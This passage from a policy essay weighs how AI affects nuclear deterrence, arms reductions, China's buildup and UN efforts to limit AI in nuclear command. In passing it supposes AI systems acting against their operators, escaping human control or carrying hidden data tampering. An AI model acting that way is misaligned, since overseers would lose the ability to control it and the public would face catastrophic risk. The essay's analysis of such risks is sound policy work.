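| AI systems act against their operators | A little, if fewer weapons are ready to fire | Strengthens the accident argument | Secure networks and better control of AI |
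| A bomb becomes easier to build or more attractive | Perhaps, if cuts support the NPT without alarming allies | Slightly strengthens the proliferation argument | Inspections and security promises |
| AI speeds up a conventional war between nuclear powers | Hardly | Adds little | Keeping conventional strikes away from nuclear command |

Ford thinks the danger in the last row could be much greater than any within nuclear command itself. An AI system built to win a conventional war might overlook entanglement and recommend destroying command posts that also serve the enemy's nuclear forces. A country with 300 warheads could panic over such an attack at least as easily as one with 3,000.

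Only AI's threat to nuclear forces gives a new reason to disarm. The main argument for keeping nuclear weapons is that the certainty of retaliation prevents major wars. If AI made retaliation uncertain, the weapons would do less to prevent war and would still carry the risk of accidents. But the same threat gives a fearful state a reason to want more missiles, so that some would survive an attack.

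The effect of cuts on damage is simpler. If nuclear war has a yearly chance *p* and would kill *D* people, the expected number of deaths per year is *pD*. With a chance of 0.5% and two billion deaths, that is 10 million, so cuts that halved the death toll would reduce expected deaths by five million a year. If AI raised the chance to 0.75%, the same cuts would reduce them by 7.5 million. AI can therefore make cuts more valuable even if they do nothing to prevent a war. Cuts that halved the toll would also lower expected deaths as long as they less than doubled the chance of war. The calculation's weakest assumption is that cuts would lower *D*, since a limited war might use only a few of the remaining weapons.

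### If AI raised the risk by half

If AI raised the yearly risk of nuclear war from 0.5% to 0.75%, the chance of at least one war in 50 years would rise from about 22% to about 31%. If the increase lasted only a decade, after which states adapted and the risk fell back, the 50-year figure would be 24%. If AI instead improved warning systems enough to cut the yearly risk to 0.4%, the figure would be 18%. No one knows which of these is closest to the truth.

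In the first of these cases, AI raises the chance of nuclear war from 22% to 31%, so more than two thirds of the risk existed before AI. People who find a 22% chance intolerable already have a reason to disarm, whether or not AI adds to the risk. Those who accept 22% because they believe nuclear weapons prevent even worse wars may well accept 31% too. An increase of this size mainly changes the conclusion for people who were close to undecided. Only a much larger increase, or the collapse of deterrence, would change many other minds.

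The moral and legal arguments don't depend on the yearly risk. If it is wrong to threaten civilians with mass killing, it remains wrong whether software gets better or worse. The duty to negotiate disarmament in Article VI of the NPT also predates current concerns about AI by decades.

### Kimball, the laureates and the Pope

Kimball makes the most direct case that AI strengthens the argument for disarmament. In a speech near Rome in July 2026, he argued that AI adds new uncertainties to an already uncertain system of deterrence. He thinks more weapons would not make anyone safer, because each nuclear state already has more than it needs by its own standards. He wants a freeze on launchers, followed by negotiated reductions.

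Kimball listed eight dangers from AI in nuclear operations. Seven of them, including automation bias, AI-generated lists of options and cyberattacks, come from how states command their weapons. Firebreaks or a ban on certain uses of AI would address these more directly than smaller arsenals would. The eighth is AI tracking of nuclear forces, which Kimball expects to push some states toward larger arsenals. His list therefore strongly supports caution with AI. It supports disarmament less directly, by adding to the ways deterrence could fail.

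In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) adds that weapons with AI-assisted targeting could strike nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation. He writes that India carried out such an attack in its 2025 conflict with Pakistan. The case is evidence that countries will take this risk, but because Pakistan didn't respond with nuclear weapons, it isn't evidence that such attacks usually lead to nuclear retaliation.

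Kimball gave his speech at a three-day assembly of Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. More than 200 people took part (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). The assembly's Rome Declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), calls for negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons within an agreed period, a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI development, and a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command.

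The assembly left "reckless" undefined, which probably made agreement easier. IPPNW, a partner in the assembly, wants a permanent barrier between AI and nuclear weapons systems, which would rule out even software that helps operators spot a faulty sensor.

The laureates warned that AI-driven information warfare could destroy the trust that negotiation and verification require, an argument other advocates of disarmament tend to leave out. If they are right, AI makes disarmament more urgent but also harder to achieve, because a government that can no longer tell real evidence of cheating from fabricated evidence will be slower to give up its last weapons.

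The Rome participants' case for abolition doesn't depend on AI, however. A similar assembly met in Chicago in July 2025 to discuss preventing nuclear war, with AI as a smaller part of the programme. UChicago News reported that the assembly's 13 laureates and 40 nuclear experts accepted that fear of nuclear war had helped preserve some stability, but called permanent dependence on that fear "a reckless gamble". The Rome participants argued much the same, that security can't rest on mutual destruction indefinitely.

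Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), inspired the Rome assembly. Encyclicals are papal letters that rank among the highest forms of Catholic teaching. In this one, which is mainly about AI, Leo rejects what he calls the "erroneous belief" that security requires nuclear deterrence. Cusimano Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, finds no difference between this position and that of Leo's predecessor, Francis, who held that merely possessing nuclear weapons is immoral. Cusimano Love teaches at the Catholic University of America and sits on the board of Kimball's association.

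When Leo presented the encyclical, he said that AI "needs to be disarmed". He meant freeing it from a race for military and commercial dominance, and he cited the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament as the model. The encyclical gives Catholics new guidance on military AI, including a demand that people stay in control of the use of force and answerable for it, but it objects to nuclear weapons on the same moral grounds as before.

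Catholic teaching was once less strict. In 1983 the American bishops accepted deterrence on condition that it was a step toward disarmament. Cusimano Love regards their letter as outdated, but it addressed what a government should do while its rivals are still armed, which a flat condemnation does not.

### Are smaller arsenals easier to destroy?

If a rival's AI makes each missile easier to find, the obvious defence is to have more missiles. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each mobile launcher, a state that cuts its force from 100 launchers to ten raises the attacker's chance of destroying all of them from 0.6% to about 60%.

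This is a serious objection, but it assumes that the remaining ten launchers are as easy to destroy as the original hundred. The table shows what happens if they are harder to destroy.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 78% | 2.2 | 8% |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |

If ten launchers each have a 50% chance of surviving an attack, five survive on average. A hundred launchers with a 5% chance each also leave five on average, but they are more likely to be wiped out completely. So how a state bases its weapons can matter more than how many it has. Having more launchers also helps B little if A's software learns to see through the camouflage they all use, so B would do better to divide its force between launchers and submarines.

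A very small nuclear force is still vulnerable to bad luck. Britain usually has one submarine on patrol, so a navy that found it would have found every British warhead at sea.

Cuts by both sides can leave a country more vulnerable to a first strike, even though, as supporters of disarmament can also reply, the attacker would have fewer weapons too. Suppose two warheads aimed at a launcher have a 95% chance of destroying it. If country B has 100 launchers, country A needs 200 warheads to aim two at each. If both sides cut by nine tenths, A has 20 warheads and B has ten launchers, so A can still aim two at each. But B's chance of losing every launcher has risen from less than 1% to about 60%.

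But if A must also cut to ten warheads, it can aim only one at each launcher, and the chance that no launcher survives falls to 8%. Mutual cuts therefore protect B when they remove attacking warheads faster than they remove targets. Missiles that carry several warheads are the best to give up, because a single one can threaten several launchers and is itself a tempting target.

Even well-designed warhead cuts would not limit the non-nuclear weapons that AI may improve most. One country could attack another's launchers with conventional missiles or drones, disrupt its communications, and shoot down the few missiles launched in response. Existing American defences could engage about 11 missiles, which would make little difference to Russia now but a great deal to a country with only ten left.

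None of this is a strong argument against large American and Russian reductions. An attack that destroyed 90% of Russia's 4,400 available warheads would leave 440. If Russia had 1,000, the same 90% loss would leave 100, which most academic specialists would say is more than enough to deter anyone. An arsenal of 300 would be reduced to 30, and one of 50 to five. The objection to cuts becomes strong somewhere in the low hundreds of warheads, which is also where Schelling and the advocates of abolition disagreed in 2009. Supporters of damage limitation would set that threshold higher.

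Pimpale expects a country that is behind in AI to enlarge its nuclear arsenal, and thinks this would work for a while. But the country could not keep this up if AI turned the cost-exchange ratio in its rival's favour. Its new missiles could also threaten the rival's silos, which would give the rival a reason to build more too and raise the risk of an accident on both sides.

### Why is China building more?

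China is the best evidence of how a state with a small arsenal behaves when it feels vulnerable. If China is building up its arsenal because it fears a disarming strike, AI that makes such a strike look easier will probably lead to even larger arsenals.

Like Zhang, analysts at Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, think China is trying to secure its second-strike capability, not to gain superiority in numbers. They see the build-up as partly a response to American missile defence and nuclear doctrine, and to worsening relations.

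Hiim, Fravel and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, emphasise another fear, that Washington might use a small number of nuclear weapons in a regional war. People in China worry about this more because the conventional balance in the region has shifted and the United States has developed nuclear weapons with lower yields. Hiding China's weapons better would not remove that worry, because it isn't about losing the whole force.

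Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, argues that military threats are not the main cause of China's nuclear buildup. American forces had improved gradually and fairly openly for decades. China didn't greatly expand its arsenal when President Reagan announced a huge missile defence programme in 1983, or when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Silos are also a costly response to missile defence, since decoys or manoeuvring missiles could counter it for less money.

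Zhao adds that many Chinese nuclear experts didn't foresee the build-up and still don't understand its military purpose. When outsiders discovered the silos, Chinese state media dismissed them as windmills. A government reacting to American weapons would have had good reason to say so and blame Washington.

Zhao's explanation combines insecurity and ambition. President Xi expected the United States to resist China's rise, and seems to believe that a more impressive arsenal will persuade Washington to accept it. In December 2012, soon after taking power, he told missile force officials to build a "powerful" force, a word earlier leaders had rarely used for this purpose. In March 2021, as relations with the West deteriorated, he ordered the armed forces to speed up. Xi has also praised Russia for putting its nuclear forces first even when its economy was declining.

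*China 2035*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, goes further and argues that China probably wants an advantage over the United States. The size of China's nuclear force so far doesn't show whether this is right. Heritage's case would be much stronger if China kept building past the American total, while the explanations based on fear would be more plausible if it levelled off at 1,000 to 1,500 warheads.

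Zhao's evidence is stronger against missile defence as the main cause of China's buildup than against fear of a first strike. Zhao accepts that large numbers of silos help prevent a disarming attack. An attacker might send two warheads to each of China's 320 new silos, or 640 in all, to be confident of destroying them. Fear that its force would not survive an attack may well have shaped what China built, while politics determined when it started and how fast it built.

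AI isn't prominent in any of these explanations, and Xi gave his first orders years before the current generation of systems existed. The build-up is therefore evidence about how states respond to insecurity in general. Zhao's argument from history may also be a poor guide to AI, because it relies on American improvements having been slow and visible, while tracking software could improve quickly and without being noticed.

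The competing explanations for China's build-up lead to different policies. If China mainly fears a disarming strike, American limits on counterforce weapons and missile defences could persuade it to stop building. If Xi mainly wants respect, those limits might help a little, but he would have less reason to trade away weapons he thinks are earning it. Zhao therefore recommends addressing the political rivalry first. Under either explanation, America's large arsenal did not prevent the build-up, and a small one would not have prevented it by itself.

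### A check on the leader in AI

Nuclear weapons might also stop the country with the best AI from dominating everyone else. Winter-Levy gave 80,000 Hours the example of North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic power but have had little success forcing it to do anything it really wants to avoid.

People who fear a world run by whoever wins the AI race have a reason to be careful about abolishing nuclear weapons, especially given Schelling's race to rearm. A disarmed world could be most dangerous while one country was far ahead in AI, because that country could use its advantage to rebuild its weapons first, or to find and destroy its rivals' facilities before they rebuilt. It would still need plutonium, but former nuclear powers might have some hidden.

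However, North Korea has about 60 warheads. If that is enough to resist a coalition a thousand times richer, then nuclear weapons can act as a check at a small fraction of current American and Russian levels, provided the force can survive an attack. The argument therefore supports keeping some weapons for now, but not thousands.

Nuclear weapons also protect only part of the world from domination. Nine states have their own, and the other 184 members of the United Nations would have to rely on an ally or do without. If nuclear weapons are the only protection against domination, each of those countries has a reason to want them, and many more states would acquire them. Nuclear weapons also don't protect people whose own government uses AI to control them, and they could shield that government from outside pressure.

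Nuclear weapons would also shield the AI leader. If the leader were building an AI system that everyone else considered dangerously unsafe, its arsenal would make it very risky to stop the project by force. The threat of nuclear retaliation might also fail to deter a system that had escaped human control, because the destruction of cities might not matter to it.

Domination may also be harder than the argument assumes. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use it to attack the Soviet Union. It later lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite its enormous technological advantage. These cases are only mildly reassuring, because the United States in the 1940s had few bombs and a public tired of war, and a government with advanced AI might need far fewer willing soldiers and officials.

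Whether nuclear weapons work as a check also depends on who is right about AI and counterforce. If Pimpale is right, the check could fail once one country had a large enough lead in AI, which is when its rivals would need it most. If Winter-Levy is right, a modest force that can hide will remain an effective check. Large arsenals would help in the cases between these two, where AI lets an attacker destroy most of a force but not all. That is a real possibility, and it is the best reason for a country behind in AI to hesitate over deep cuts.

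### Dealing with the AI risks directly

Much of the danger in the table can be remedied without changing arsenals. Lalwani listed several steps that make sense however AI develops. Governments could bring AI specialists into nuclear policy, check nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, keep lines of communication open, and avoid talk of racing to build a wonder weapon. A government can take most of these steps by itself.

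Ford adds that AI might improve on the present system, for example by helping a president work out an option that spares certain targets. He asks critics to compare AI with the few minutes and limited list of options a president has now, not with an ideal in which the president has days to think. That comparison is fair, but software that makes a limited strike easier to plan could also make it easier to order.

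If modest measures like the six in the survey by Williams and colleagues halved a yearly risk of 0.75%, the chance of war over 50 years would fall from 31% to 17%. That is lower than it was before the assumed effect of AI, so a government could undo the harm from most of the AI threats without disarmament.

But 17% is still very high, and these measures wouldn't reduce the number of deaths if war came anyway. There is also a limit to how safe a state can make its deterrent, because, as Ford observes, deterrence requires deliberately creating some risk of escalation, and removing all of it would mean having "no deterrence". Careful engineering can remove the accidental risk, but the deliberate risk will remain for as long as states rely on nuclear threats.

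Kimball complains that governments aren't adopting direct remedies. Nuclear states have endorsed human control over launch decisions, but they haven't agreed on what it means or held sustained talks on how to implement it. This is true, but the same governments are even less willing to negotiate reductions. If Washington, Moscow and Beijing can't agree on what a human in the loop must do, they are unlikely to agree on how many warheads to destroy. Working on the easier measures doesn't prevent cuts, and it might give officials some of the contacts and habits that later talks would need.

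### Nuclear work or work on AI?

Some philosophers and donors try to decide which global problems deserve the next dollar or the next career. Those known as longtermists give great weight to people who could live in the distant future, so they care especially about risks of extinction or permanent collapse. They often compare problems with a simple formula:

good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

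Scale is the good that would come from solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources, so it falls as the total grows.

Longtermists usually consider AI a far larger problem than nuclear war. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. He put it at about one in ten from AI that doesn't share human aims and one in 1,000 from nuclear war. If the two problems were equally tractable, these figures would support putting additional money into AI until it received a hundred times as much as nuclear work.

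The difference shrinks when people forecast lesser disasters. In a 2022 tournament, experts put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, and the chance that nuclear weapons would do so at 8%. Superforecasters gave 2% for AI and 4% for nuclear weapons. Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Nuclear war can kill billions of people but would probably leave survivors, so how it ranks against AI depends heavily on how much weight one gives to future generations. The forecasters also made their estimates before most of the recent progress in AI, and many would probably rate it as more dangerous now.

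Neglect is harder to compare. Governments pay thousands of diplomats, inspectors and officers to manage nuclear risks, whereas AI safety was a tiny field until recently. But funding for AI safety has grown quickly, and independent nuclear policy work has lost support. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of that work, announced in 2021 that it was leaving the field. A small grant may therefore achieve more in nuclear policy than one would expect from government budgets.

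Efforts to reduce nuclear risk have the better record, but work on AI may now have a better chance of making progress. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen by more than 80% since 1986, partly because of treaties and inspections, but no negotiations on further cuts are under way. Rules for advanced AI are still unsettled, and a handful of companies build the leading systems. Clarke reports that in July more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Nobody yet knows whether such tools would work.

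The comparison is fairly convincing as advice to a young researcher or a donor who could support either field and cares most about extinction. It is less useful to governments, which can work on both. It also treats the two problems as separate, but a nuclear crisis between the United States and China would wreck the cooperation that safer AI may require. Winter-Levy thinks AI specialists generally don't know enough about deterrence and nuclear specialists don't follow the latest advances in AI. Few people work on both, so an experienced arms control negotiator could probably do more good by learning how AI affects missile forces than by leaving nuclear policy.

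## What would limits on AI in nuclear command achieve?

Governments could limit what AI does in the systems that warn of an attack and carry launch orders, whether or not they reduce the number of warheads. They have come closest to agreeing on human control, the commitment that a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons. That commitment rules out a machine that launches by itself, but in most of the ways AI could contribute to a mistaken launch, a person gives the order after receiving bad information.

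### Promises of human control

Kimball gathered the main official statements in the notes to the July 2026 speech near Rome. They cover different parts of the process.

| Date | Who made the statement | What people must control | Does it cover the information leaders receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, Britain and the United States | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
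| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| 2024 | US Congress, in law | Carrying out the president's decisions | No |
| May 2026 | Russia, in its report to the NPT conference | People play a "decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| 2026 | United States, in its report to the NPT conference | "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use | Yes |

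Even the broadest of these promises leave a lot of room for interpretation. The word "critical" in the 2022 statement lets each government judge which actions matter. The promise in the 2026 American report omits that word and requires a human in the loop "in all cases", but an officer who simply forwards a machine-written summary might count as that human. Russia calls its approach an "immutable constant", which is compatible with its partly automated Perimeter system because an officer makes the last decision.

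The Biden-Xi statement is the only one in the table that includes China, and it covers only the final decision. It is also not a treaty, and one of the two presidents who made it has left office. Kimball argues that policies governments can change at will are inadequate, and wants national laws and international agreements instead. The State Department's 2023 draft of a declaration on military AI repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word, but the current version omits it.

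Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons still have some value. A state might automate retaliation to make its threats more believable, but that works only if its rivals know about the automation. A government that had promised human control would have to break its word publicly to get this benefit. The promise does less to prevent a state from secretly building such a system as insurance.

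### The General Assembly's attempt

Mexico led an effort to turn these separate promises into a general rule. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) began as a draft from Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. The UN General Assembly adopted the final text as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025.

In the preamble, the Assembly calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and adds that reducing risks is no substitute for disarmament. It expresses concern that AI could distort decisions and shorten the time for making them, especially the decision to launch, and that AI systems can malfunction, be hacked, or produce false and misleading results. The Assembly takes note of the Biden-Xi statement and the French and British promises. It also says that AI could help states verify disarmament.

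Four numbered paragraphs follow:

1. The Assembly demands that states maintain human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, with or without AI, until they have eliminated nuclear weapons.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that haven't yet done so to publish policies that put this control into practice and rule out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It also asks them to tell relevant forums voluntarily what they are doing, as far as national security allows.
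3. It stresses an urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states would work out in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of its next session, in 2026.

The resolution isn't legally binding and doesn't define "control" or "oversight". It also doesn't prohibit AI in nuclear command. Its first two paragraphs explicitly cover systems that already use AI, and call only for people to stay in charge of them.

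The UN General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

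The *Explanation of vote* by France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2025) objects only that the resolution doesn't sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. It then repeats the three governments' own promise of human control. They therefore rejected a resolution whose main demand resembles something they already say they do, although it also asks them to explain how they do it.

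*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) summarises the other explanations. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. China abstained, but its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan objected that the text ignored dangers outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear states run those systems and what they disclose. Mennesson and Harjani report no reasons from India, Israel or North Korea. India had told the same UN committee in October that human judgement and oversight of military AI are essential, according to *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an article from the Indian think tank ORF.

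Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear powers wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. The US delegation's comments on a companion resolution about military AI in general support this. The delegation warned about "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology, as quoted in Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier.

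The sponsors had already softened the draft to win support. In the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt regretted how much ambition the text had lost and complained that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Zimbabwe (2025) voted for the resolution but insisted that human control is not a licence to use nuclear weapons, a fair concern given that the bombing of Hiroshima was fully under human control.

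It is unclear whether the Assembly has voted on the subject again in its 2026 session. On 4 December 2026, at the end of the first UN conference to review the ban treaty, the treaty's members called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. According to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

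### What the person deciding sees

A president who decides alone can still depend on software for the warning, the summary of the crisis and the list of possible responses. This dependence is growing. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help analyse and interpret large streams of data.

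A government could keep a promise of human control over nuclear launches while AI still raises the risk of a mistaken launch. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 false alarms reach a country's leaders over several decades, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading them to launch. The chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 2%. If the leaders instead see only a confidently worded, machine-written summary, and the chance for each alarm rises to 1 in 100, the overall chance rises to about 18%, even though a person still makes every decision.

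The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that Sam Nunn co-founded, argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that meaningful control is hard to define if AI speeds up a crisis so much that people need AI to keep up. It adds that intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting software can all influence a nuclear decision. Much of this work takes place outside the command system, a gap Pakistan also identified in the resolution. Stronger limits would have to cover the steps before the final order.

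### Separation and firebreaks

Kimball proposes that software that helps with early warning should have no physical connection to the systems that can launch a weapon. A false detection, or an intruder who had taken over the warning software, could not then trigger a launch directly, because people would have to relay the warning.

Keeping warning systems separate from launch systems would require little change in the United States at present, because officers already brief the president and a separate coded order goes to the crews. It would mainly prevent engineers from joining the two systems later to save time. It would be harder to accept for a country that wanted to launch on warning and had only a few minutes to do so. It would also limit the Pentagon's plans to integrate nuclear and conventional networks. Separation can't stop officers from believing a false warning and passing it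 on. It also has to cover maintenance laptops and software updates, because malware such as Stuxnet can cross a physical gap.

A firebreak is a barrier that stops an automated process from leading to nuclear use without human approval. Unlike separation, which limits the connections between systems, a firebreak limits the actions software may take. Kimball would place firebreaks in advanced command systems to block any action leading to nuclear use or escalation. For example, software might be allowed to report a possible attack but need an officer's approval to raise the alert level or order launchers out of their garrisons. Stock exchanges have a similar safeguard that automatically pauses trading when prices fall too far.

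Firebreaks would be most useful against a spiral in which two countries' systems react to each other faster than people can follow. But they may also stop a valid order. If three barriers each stop 90% of mistaken actions, only one in 1,000 gets through all of them. If each barrier also wrongly blocks 1% of valid orders, about 3% of those orders will fail. A government that fears a surprise attack may find that unacceptable, although it matters less if submarines can retaliate hours later.

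The one-in-1,000 figure also holds only if the three people who approve an action judge it independently. If the second and third approve it because the first did, one mistaken action in ten will get through. Each approver therefore needs separate information and enough time to use it, which makes a good firebreak slower than one that only requires an officer to press a button.

### Keeping AI out of target selection

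Kimball would also prohibit AI-assisted software from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or choosing new ones after a nuclear war has begun. This would prevent a program from leaving out a sensible option or making a limited strike look safer than it is. But Ford hopes planners will use AI to find options that kill fewer people, and the prohibition would prevent that too.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as target selection. Planners have used computers for decades, so a ban has to distinguish AI from ordinary software. Mennesson and Harjani offer a workable distinction: AI systems learn from large sets of data and don't just follow rules that programmers wrote in advance. But if a trained program finds a mobile launcher in a satellite image and a human planner then adds it to the target list, it is unclear whether AI has selected the target. A ban that covered only the list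 would do little about false detections, but extending it to image analysis would take away one of the most useful military applications of AI.

States would probably resist either version. A comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, which ORF reproduces, found that American and Chinese sources describe AI as useful for improving targeting, and Russian sources describe it as useful for planning retaliation.

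A narrower rule would forbid software from generating new nuclear options during a crisis, when nobody has time to check them. Planners could still use the software in peacetime to look for errors and missing alternatives. The rule would mainly hinder commanders who want to strike moving targets during a nuclear war.

### How much testing is enough?

Testing standards could require a state to test an AI system on realistic data, feed it deliberately false information, and measure how often trained staff catch its errors. They would also require new tests after each major update. These tests would identify software that fails often or changes its answer for trivial reasons.

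Tests would be much less useful for detecting rare failures than common ones. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. A tester needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that it is below one in 10,000. The tests must also resemble the cases the system will handle in use.

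Realistic tests are feasible for software that recognises missile launches. But for software that judges whether an enemy is about to start a nuclear war, 30,000 simulated crises would mainly show how it handles the simulator. Mennesson and Harjani warn that a system may do well in simulations but poorly in real operations. They add that someone could tamper with its training data in a way that stays hidden until a crisis.

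A strict standard would allow some uses of AI in nuclear command and exclude others without needing a list of banned products. It would also delay updates. If each one needs months of testing, operators may have to keep running a version with a known security flaw, so the standard would need a quicker route for small fixes.

### Fail-safe reviews

Tests of individual programs can miss errors that arise from how the programs work together. A fail-safe review is a state's own systematic check of its nuclear systems for paths to unauthorised, mistaken or accidental use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for these reviews, wants them to be independent, regular and broad enough to include related systems outside nuclear command. A review could reveal, for example, that three reports that seem to confirm one another all depend on the same image-recognition program.

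The United States carried out a review of this kind in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines some of the assumptions behind past safety procedures, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Few people understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI, so a review team would need experts in each. Some of the AI experts would probably have to come from companies that sell to the military.

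Reviews take skilled people away from other work, and they produce a list of weaknesses that foreign spies would want. They also go out of date quickly when software changes every few months. A state would do better to review its systems whenever it gives AI a new task than to wait for a fixed date. Even so, reviews probably offer the most benefit for the effort of all these measures. A government can start one without negotiating with anyone, and it benefits from fixing its own faults even if its rivals do nothing.

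### A promise not to hack nuclear command

No country can by itself remove the danger that an intrusion into its nuclear command system will look like the start of an attack. Nuclear powers could promise one another not to use cyberattacks against these systems. If they kept the promise, leaders who lost contact with a radar would have less reason to think they had to launch nuclear weapons before losing everything.

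Part of this has a precedent. In a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. A modern version could also cover escaped AI agents.

A promise not to hack would also require states to give up some military advantages. A government that wants to limit damage to itself may hope to disrupt an enemy's launch orders. Intelligence agencies may also want access to an enemy's nuclear communications, which can reassure them, for instance by showing that an alarming exercise is only an exercise. States could try to prohibit sabotage and permit spying, but the two often look alike to the victim. A ban on all intrusions would be clearer, but states would lose more intelligence.

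Entanglement also makes it hard to decide which systems the promise should cover. If a satellite serves both nuclear and conventional forces, a state that had made the promise could not hack it even in a conventional war. Its rival would then have a reason to run more of its ordinary military traffic through nuclear networks for protection, worsening the entanglement. The promise would work best for a short list of systems that each side had agreed to keep separate, such as the links that carry launch orders. It would not stop a criminal group or a third country from hacking those systems, and a state might cheat without anyone noticing.

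### Reporting and audits

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to regularly tell a standing group of government experts which AI tools are in their command systems and what they have done to reduce the risks. This goes beyond resolution 80/23, which asks for information on a voluntary basis.

Government reports on AI in nuclear command are mainly useful for correcting exaggerated fears, because a state that believes its rival has automated its launch process may decide to speed up its own. They don't directly prevent technical errors. A useful report could cover the jobs AI does, whether operators can still see each sensor's readings, and when independent experts last reviewed the system. A government could provide this information without publishing software or describing how a radar works.

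But even general information can help an attacker. If a state disclosed that one program combined all its warning data, an enemy would know which program to corrupt. Governments may therefore publish only reassuring phrases, as Russia largely did in its May 2026 report. Audits by each country's own security-cleared officials could go into more detail. The US Government Accountability Office already examines American nuclear programmes for Congress, and could publish a summary while keeping the rest secret. Russia, China and North Korea have no comparably independent auditor, so rivals would have less reason to believe those countries' audits.

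### Would a complete ban be safer?

A complete ban on AI in nuclear command would be simpler than this collection of limits. It would avoid arguments about which uses are critical and remove the danger that a harmless tool is gradually used for more important work. The weaknesses Mennesson and Harjani list, including scarce data, hidden tampering and operators' excessive trust in AI under pressure, are a reasonable basis for keeping AI out of many of these jobs.

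But a ban would also rule out uses that make a mistaken launch less likely. ORF argues that AI could process warning data more accurately and reduce false alarms, which might prevent an accidental launch. Officers could undo that benefit if they trusted the remaining alarms too much, so they would have to keep checking them.

The case for AI is stronger in computer security, because a ban that covered security testing would force defenders to search by hand for flaws that attackers can find with current models. If such testing were allowed, defenders could run a model on a copy of the software isolated from live sensors and launch systems, and have engineers check each repair.

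These are good reasons to reject a complete ban, but they don't justify the votes against resolution 80/23, which would allow all of these uses. They support limits that depend on what the AI is used for. AI could look for faults and offer a second opinion on sensor data, but it should not be the only source of a warning or write a president's options in a crisis. To keep AI's second opinion from becoming the only one, a government would also have to keep paying for the separate sensors and the analysts who can read them without AI.

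## What would limits on nuclear forces and launch postures achieve?

Even good rules for AI in nuclear command would leave the missiles and the plans for firing them unchanged. Some leaders would still have only minutes to decide whether to launch, and some governments would still fear losing their launchers in an attack. Several proposals would instead change the weapons or the plans.

### Waiting for an attack to land

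Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. In the mildest version, which needs no new equipment, a president would tell the armed forces to stop planning to launch on sensor reports alone, and would decide whether to retaliate only after warheads had exploded. A stricter version would make a quick launch physically impossible, for example by storing warheads apart from their missiles, as China does with most of its warheads.

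Either version would protect against AI errors better than most rules about software could. A false alarm, whether from a bad sensor, an intruder or a misleading machine-written summary, becomes obvious within about half an hour, when nothing explodes. Waiting wouldn't stop a leader who had decided to strike first, and it would help less if an accident or a terrorist bomb caused a real explosion.

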